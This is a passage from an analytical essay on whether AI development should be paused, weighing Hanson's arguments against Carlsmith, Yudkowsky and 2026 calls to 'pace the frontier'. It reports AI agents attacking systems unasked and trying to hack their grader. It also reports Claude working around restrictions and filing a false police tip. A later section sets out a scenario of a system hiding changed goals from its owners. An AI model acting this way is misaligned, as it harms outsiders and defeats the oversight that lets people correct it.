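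Carlsmith draws roughly this conclusion himself. He thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most useful for safety research. Restarting development would also be difficult. To judge whether a new American system was safe, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable secrets, and the American government would expect the Chinese government to obtain them immediately.

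Carlsmith concedes that restraining AI has other drawbacks. A regime strong enough to restrain great powers could concentrate power dangerously, which also worries Hanson. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian countries. A badly designed pause could provoke a backlash, or let progress build up and then arrive all at once. Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that safe AI might remove. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ruins humanity's future at about 0.1 percent, and the average person's yearly risk of dying at about 0.75 percent. By his rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore criticises advocates who would keep a pause in place until someone proves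 AI safe.

### The calls to slow down

Carlsmith had written that political will was the main obstacle and that it might change quickly. Within six months it had changed among the people who build AI. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

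In September Anthropic's chief executive joined them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei agreed with critics of the 2023 letter that a pause had made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

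Leaders of rival companies backed him. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we need to pace the frontier", in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. Cowen's argument depends most on these people continuing to compete, and a few years earlier it would have been hard to imagine them all asking to slow down.

But they were asking for a slowdown, and Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan has three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised to do the same. This access lets outsiders check a company's promises but doesn't slow anything down. In the second step, companies in democracies would coordinate to limit the speed of progress, though Amodei warns that some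 of this is legally difficult without government help. The third step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

A company can decide by itself not to release a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI made this decision during a fierce commercial race, so competition doesn't force companies to sell whatever they build. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and not much else, according to an article quoted in Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

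Many powerful people wanted no slowdown. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has an interest in speed, and its chief executive's advice was to "run as fast as you can", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed from the Guardian. Smith listed among the main opponents investors and the Trump administration, which feared for economic growth. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws that would let the government block risky training, though he still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

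This suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Unlike Sacks, he concludes that governments should regulate the industry because it can't be trusted to regulate itself, and he thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Sacks's objection concerns who would gain from a slowdown, but companies with selfish motives can still propose a workable law. His objection affects whether a slowdown is feasible mainly because he advises the president who would have to sign such a law.

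Abroad, Cowen's pessimism has held up better. In June, Ferguson, who also signed the economists' statement, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). In September, China dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. America's lead in computing power helps explain this response. It gives Americans room to slow down, but Beijing may think a joint slowdown would keep China behind. One expert told CNA that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

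The United States still has no binding limit on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Cowen's "not much" accurately describes what has slowed AI so far, but it is less convincing as a claim about what could slow it, since legislators have already drafted bills that would grant these powers and several of the companies concerned have asked for something similar.

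In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to have a better chance of passing a bill when they take control of both chambers in January 2027. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028.

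## Would a pause do more harm than the danger it guards against?

Hanson fears that laws like these would succeed in stopping AI. He thinks frightened people have already stopped several promising technologies, and that stopping this one could deprive humanity of most of AI's benefits.

### Steady growth and tolerable managers

Hanson's March 2023 argument starts from the observation that total output has grown fairly steadily because innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. He assumes that the economy now doubles every fifteen years, which is about 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth has lately been closer to 3 percent, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. If past trends continue, he expects the economy to take about a decade to shift to doubling every few months. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

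He considers a decade plenty of time for companies' ordinary testing to catch AI systems that misbehave, but most of that time could pass before most of the change happens. If the economy's doubling time shrank by the same percentage every year, from fifteen years to three months, the economy would roughly double in the first five years of the decade and grow almost tenfold in the last year.

Hanson then asks how well people could control AI systems that run businesses. He compares these systems to today's managers, who collect agency rents, which are whatever managers keep for themselves because the people they work for can't fully watch them. Competition between organisations keeps these rents tolerable. AI managers would be faster and more culturally distant than human ones, so he allows that rents might rise two- to fourfold. He thinks people could live with that in a rich and growing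 economy.

Whether they could depends on the share managers keep now, and he gives no figure. If managers keep 5 percent of what a business earns, four times that is 20 percent, and the owners would still do well. If managers keep 25 percent, the owners would be left with nothing. Hanson also notes that economists haven't found that rents grow with the gap in intelligence between manager and owner. But they have studied only people, and the gaps between people are much smaller than the one he is asking about.

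Hanson had applied the same reasoning to loss of control in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post from June 2022. People mostly hurt each other within relationships such as employment, and competition limits the harm, because a mistreated worker can find another job. He expects this to continue when AI systems fill these roles. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. If an AI running a whole firm or army stopped obeying, that would be a coup, and he doesn't see why outsiders should fear it more than a coup by humans. This argument is more convincing for firms than for armies, since people have good reason to care who controls a neighboring country's missiles.

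### What foom would need

Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a world of competing AI systems. He and Hanson argued about this at length in 2008, when both wrote for Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a few key insights could suddenly make one system far more capable than everything else on Earth. Hanson thought progress in something as broad as "mental tasks" would come from many small advances, which add up to a fairly smooth total even when each one comes suddenly.

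In his 2023 writing he describes what foom would require:

1. One small project finds a way of improving AI that is far faster than earlier methods and works across a very wide range of tasks.
2. The project keeps this method from its rivals while its system's power explodes.
3. The system can manage its own enormous internal coordination problems.
4. The system is an agent with its own plans and goals, rather than a tool.
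5. Its goals, which matched its owners' wishes in earlier tests, change radically as it grows.
6. The owners don't notice in time, either because the change is too fast or because the system hides it.

In his Quillette essay, he puts the probability of all this at much less than 1 percent. He doesn't give a number for each condition, but if, for example, each had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 0.4 percent.

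The conditions probably aren't independent, though. A system that hides its intentions makes both the fifth and sixth more likely, and a method for improving AI in general would probably help with many tasks at once. The third condition relies too heavily on the comparison with large organisations. A company can't rewrite its employees' brains to make them cooperate, whereas training adjusts all the parts of a neural network together. Many pessimists would reject the fifth condition as stated, because they think a system's goals might differ from its owners' from the start without the tests showing it.

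Hanson wrote in March 2023 that chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared. That was true of ChatGPT, but by late 2026 companies were selling AI agents, and Amodei was warning that AI increasingly helped to build its successors. Still, no project has pulled far ahead of the rest, and the leading companies' models remain close in ability. So far, Hanson's prediction about sudden jumps has held up better than his description of the technology.

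### The conversations of 2023

Hanson defended these views in interviews and debates, including the one with Tallinn. His university page, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, lists many of them. One of the fullest was with the political writer Richard Hanania, who released it on 13 March 2023 as *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*. Hanania also invited Yudkowsky but couldn't get him.

In the transcript *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson says any ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts. It can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet no corporation has taken over the world. Hanania replies that humans improve their societies vastly faster than chimpanzees do, so something much smarter than humans might outpace us by as much. Hanson answers that investors already look for the places where improvement is cheapest, so an extra dollar earns about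 the same everywhere, and a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat the market.

That explains why intelligence earns no special return among human firms, but it doesn't really answer Hanania, because chimpanzees could never invest in humans.

Hanania also asked why programmers couldn't just tell a powerful AI not to make humanity regret creating it. Hanson said it might comply by rearranging people's brains so they never regretted anything. But he thinks such puzzles mostly come from imagining a single system with no equals. If there were a million similar systems, each would have to do its job without angering the others.

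Hanson's opponents doubt that those other systems would protect people. A commenter on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* pointed out that European powers competed and even fought one another, yet still cut their native allies out of the deals they reached. This argument requires only that AI systems find it easier to rob humans than each other, a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's idea that they would merge into one, which Hanson finds quite implausible.

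Hanson's best answer, in the Quillette essay, is that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property but don't, and economists don't think kindness is the main reason. People fear punishment, and they fear that one successful grab would lead to others in which they might be the victims. Such fears would protect humans as long as AI systems thought they could become victims too. The protection would be much weaker if AI systems could reliably treat humans as a special case, as the European powers did with their allies.

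### Waiting for real problems

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues that even people who take the danger seriously should mostly wait to work on it, though he allows for exceptions. He says someone in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations. In his view, engineers learn to control systems by using them, and money invested today will pay for more research later, when researchers know what they are dealing with.

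*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that current knowledge of how to control AI is very inadequate and that the comparison with 1500 has some merit, but denies that it fits today's situation. One difference is that people in 1500 had four centuries to learn, while an AI company may have only a few years between the first worrying behaviour and a system that could do real damage.

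Hanson's advice was also conditional. He wanted to work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems to manage". Some concrete problems had appeared by October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

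These incidents test one of Hanson's main premises. In the Quillette essay, he says that when an AI's values go wrong, the harm falls mostly on the organisations that make it and their customers, so both have good reason to monitor it closely. Here some of the harm fell on outsiders, and Anthropic took two months to find an action on a police website. But Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, published the findings and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is roughly how Hanson expects companies to learn. The incidents count against his claim about who is harmed, but they are too small to be much evidence of whether companies would catch a serious failure in time.

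Hanson would address harm to outsiders with wider liability and perhaps compulsory insurance, which suits accidents that are serious but survivable. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder causes almost no damage, so suing over it would give a company little reason to prevent another. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people, and there might be no court left to order the payment. Liability could deter such a catastrophe only if courts punished smaller failures of the same kind much more heavily than the damage alone would justify.

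To protect people against sudden mass unemployment, Hanson proposes what he calls robots-took-most-jobs insurance. The owners of AI, and of the hardware, energy and land it needs, would grow rich then, while nearly everyone else would lose their wages. The insurance would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of those owners' assets, and only if AI had suddenly taken most jobs. The assets would be worth most when policyholders needed the money, so the insurer should be able to pay. Hanson prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the AI economy might be concentrated in a few countries. But someone has to buy the policies beforehand. Hanson suggests that individuals or benefactors could buy them, which leaves the poorest people dependent on charity or their governments.

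### Are AIs rivals or descendants?

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI comes from prejudice. In the Quillette essay he calls it "othering", which means treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it seems dangerously different. He argues that over the last few centuries people have usually done better by trading with former enemies than by trying to control or isolate them. He also opposes enslaving AI systems that might resent it, partly because they could revolt. AI systems can multiply easily, so he expects competition to push their wages down to what they need to keep running. Freeing them would therefore cost their owners little.

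Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees that Hanson has noticed a real tension, since people who worry about AI do fear an uncontrolled other. But he doubts that such fear is always the bad kind of othering. He points out that Yudkowsky and people like him object to being killed, which anyone can do without prejudice. They generally care about the welfare of AI systems and don't mind that AI minds are made of silicon.

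The charge is stronger against people who talk about "the AIs" as a single side in a coming war. Clever people could in principle unite against everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a team, and AI systems with different makers and jobs might not either.

In *This time is always different*, published around the middle of 2026, Hanson writes that AI systems are humanity's descendants rather than its rivals. He says they inherit human values, including some respect for ancestors, because people are making them from human texts. He expects them to differ from us, disagree with us and win conflicts with us, as descendants usually do. He accepts that they might kill us but doesn't expect it. He returned to the subject in September 2026 with a post on Overcoming Bias called "Don't Other AIs".

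The disagreement is about values as well as facts. Hanania noted that Hanson expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, and that the planet's rulers are then unlikely to be very similar to us. Hanson can accept this because he sees those rulers as our heirs. Many people who want a pause would call that future a catastrophe even if nobody died violently.

### Could a pause become permanent?

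Hanson's example is nuclear power. He thinks fearful regulation has blocked most of its potential for seventy years. People who would accept large delays to avoid a tiny risk from AI assume they would get the same progress later. He thinks growth is more fragile than that and might not restart.

Readers of Hanson's 2026 post argued about his example of nuclear power. One cited the 94 reactors operating in the United States and dozens more in other countries, and another replied that the potential had been vastly larger. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, so fear didn't stop the technology everywhere. High construction costs also held it back, and regulation is only one of their causes. The example does show that rules can keep a technology far below its potential for decades. That is harmful enough to support Hanson's argument, but it isn't a permanent stop.

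In the same post he says he knows of no case where a committee with the power to delay a big change until it seemed good eventually let it through. Authorities typically just blocked the change until outside forces undid the block. The recombinant DNA halt of the 1970s is a partial counterexample, because biologists resumed work under guidelines that the American government issued in 1976 and later relaxed. But scientists ran that halt themselves, and it covered a few kinds of experiment rather than a whole industry.

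In June 2026, the US government halted Anthropic's Claude Fable. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the official reasons boneheaded but welcomed the precedent because it showed that governments can pause AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A short interruption to one company's product is weak evidence about a worldwide pause on training, but it does show that a line of models can continue after an official halt.

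Hanson's argument is in one way stronger for a worldwide pause than for his historical cases. When one region blocks a technology, its people can see others getting rich from it and change their minds. If the whole world paused, nobody could see what they were missing. But a pause that complete would be the hardest to enforce, and Hanson calls the powers it would need "scary huge". A looser pause would need less power but be more likely to collapse. The AI safety researcher Katja Grace argued in November 2026 that a stop would probably not last. If she is right, Hanson's worst case is less likely, but so is the decades-long delay that some people hope for.

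A pause could also last because investors lose interest. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that rapidly growing investment drives much of AI's current progress and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Progress would then depend on better computer chips. But if chips did keep improving, restarting would get cheaper every year, so this is a stronger argument for expecting a long delay than a permanent one.

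Hanson adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. How much they would learn depends on what is paused. Under the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed, researchers could have kept studying existing systems, though they would have learned nothing directly about the stronger ones they were worried about.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that it becomes permanent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a future with AI is worth 100, a permanent halt is worth 20 and extinction is worth 0. Without a pause, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, so going ahead is worth 90 on average. A pause cuts that chance to 5 percent if development later resumes, but with probability *q* it never resumes. The pause is then worth 95(1 − *q*) + 20*q* on average, which is more than 90 only when *q* is below about 7 percent. If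 a permanent halt is worth 60 instead, the limit rises to about 14 percent.

Someone who accepts these numbers should therefore worry about even a modest chance of a permanent halt. But the result depends just as much on the size of the danger. If a pause would cut the chance of extinction from 30 percent to 10 percent, with a halt still worth 20, it would be worthwhile as long as *q* was below about 29 percent. If it would cut the chance only from 10 percent to 9 percent, *q* would have to be below about 1.4 percent. Hanson puts the chance of foom well below 1 percent, so on his figures almost any chance of a permanent halt would outweigh the benefit of a pause.

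Hanson would probably also change the values. In May 2023 he asked readers of *Overcoming Bias* to imagine a future in which people had forever prevented any AI that might take control, as a way to appreciate what AI offers. If AI systems are descendants, a future in which they outlive humanity isn't worth 0 to him. If that outcome is worth 40 and a halt is worth 20, then with the original risks the pause is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 4 percent. Someone who gives that outcome no value should keep the limit at 7 percent, even if they agree with Hanson about every probability.
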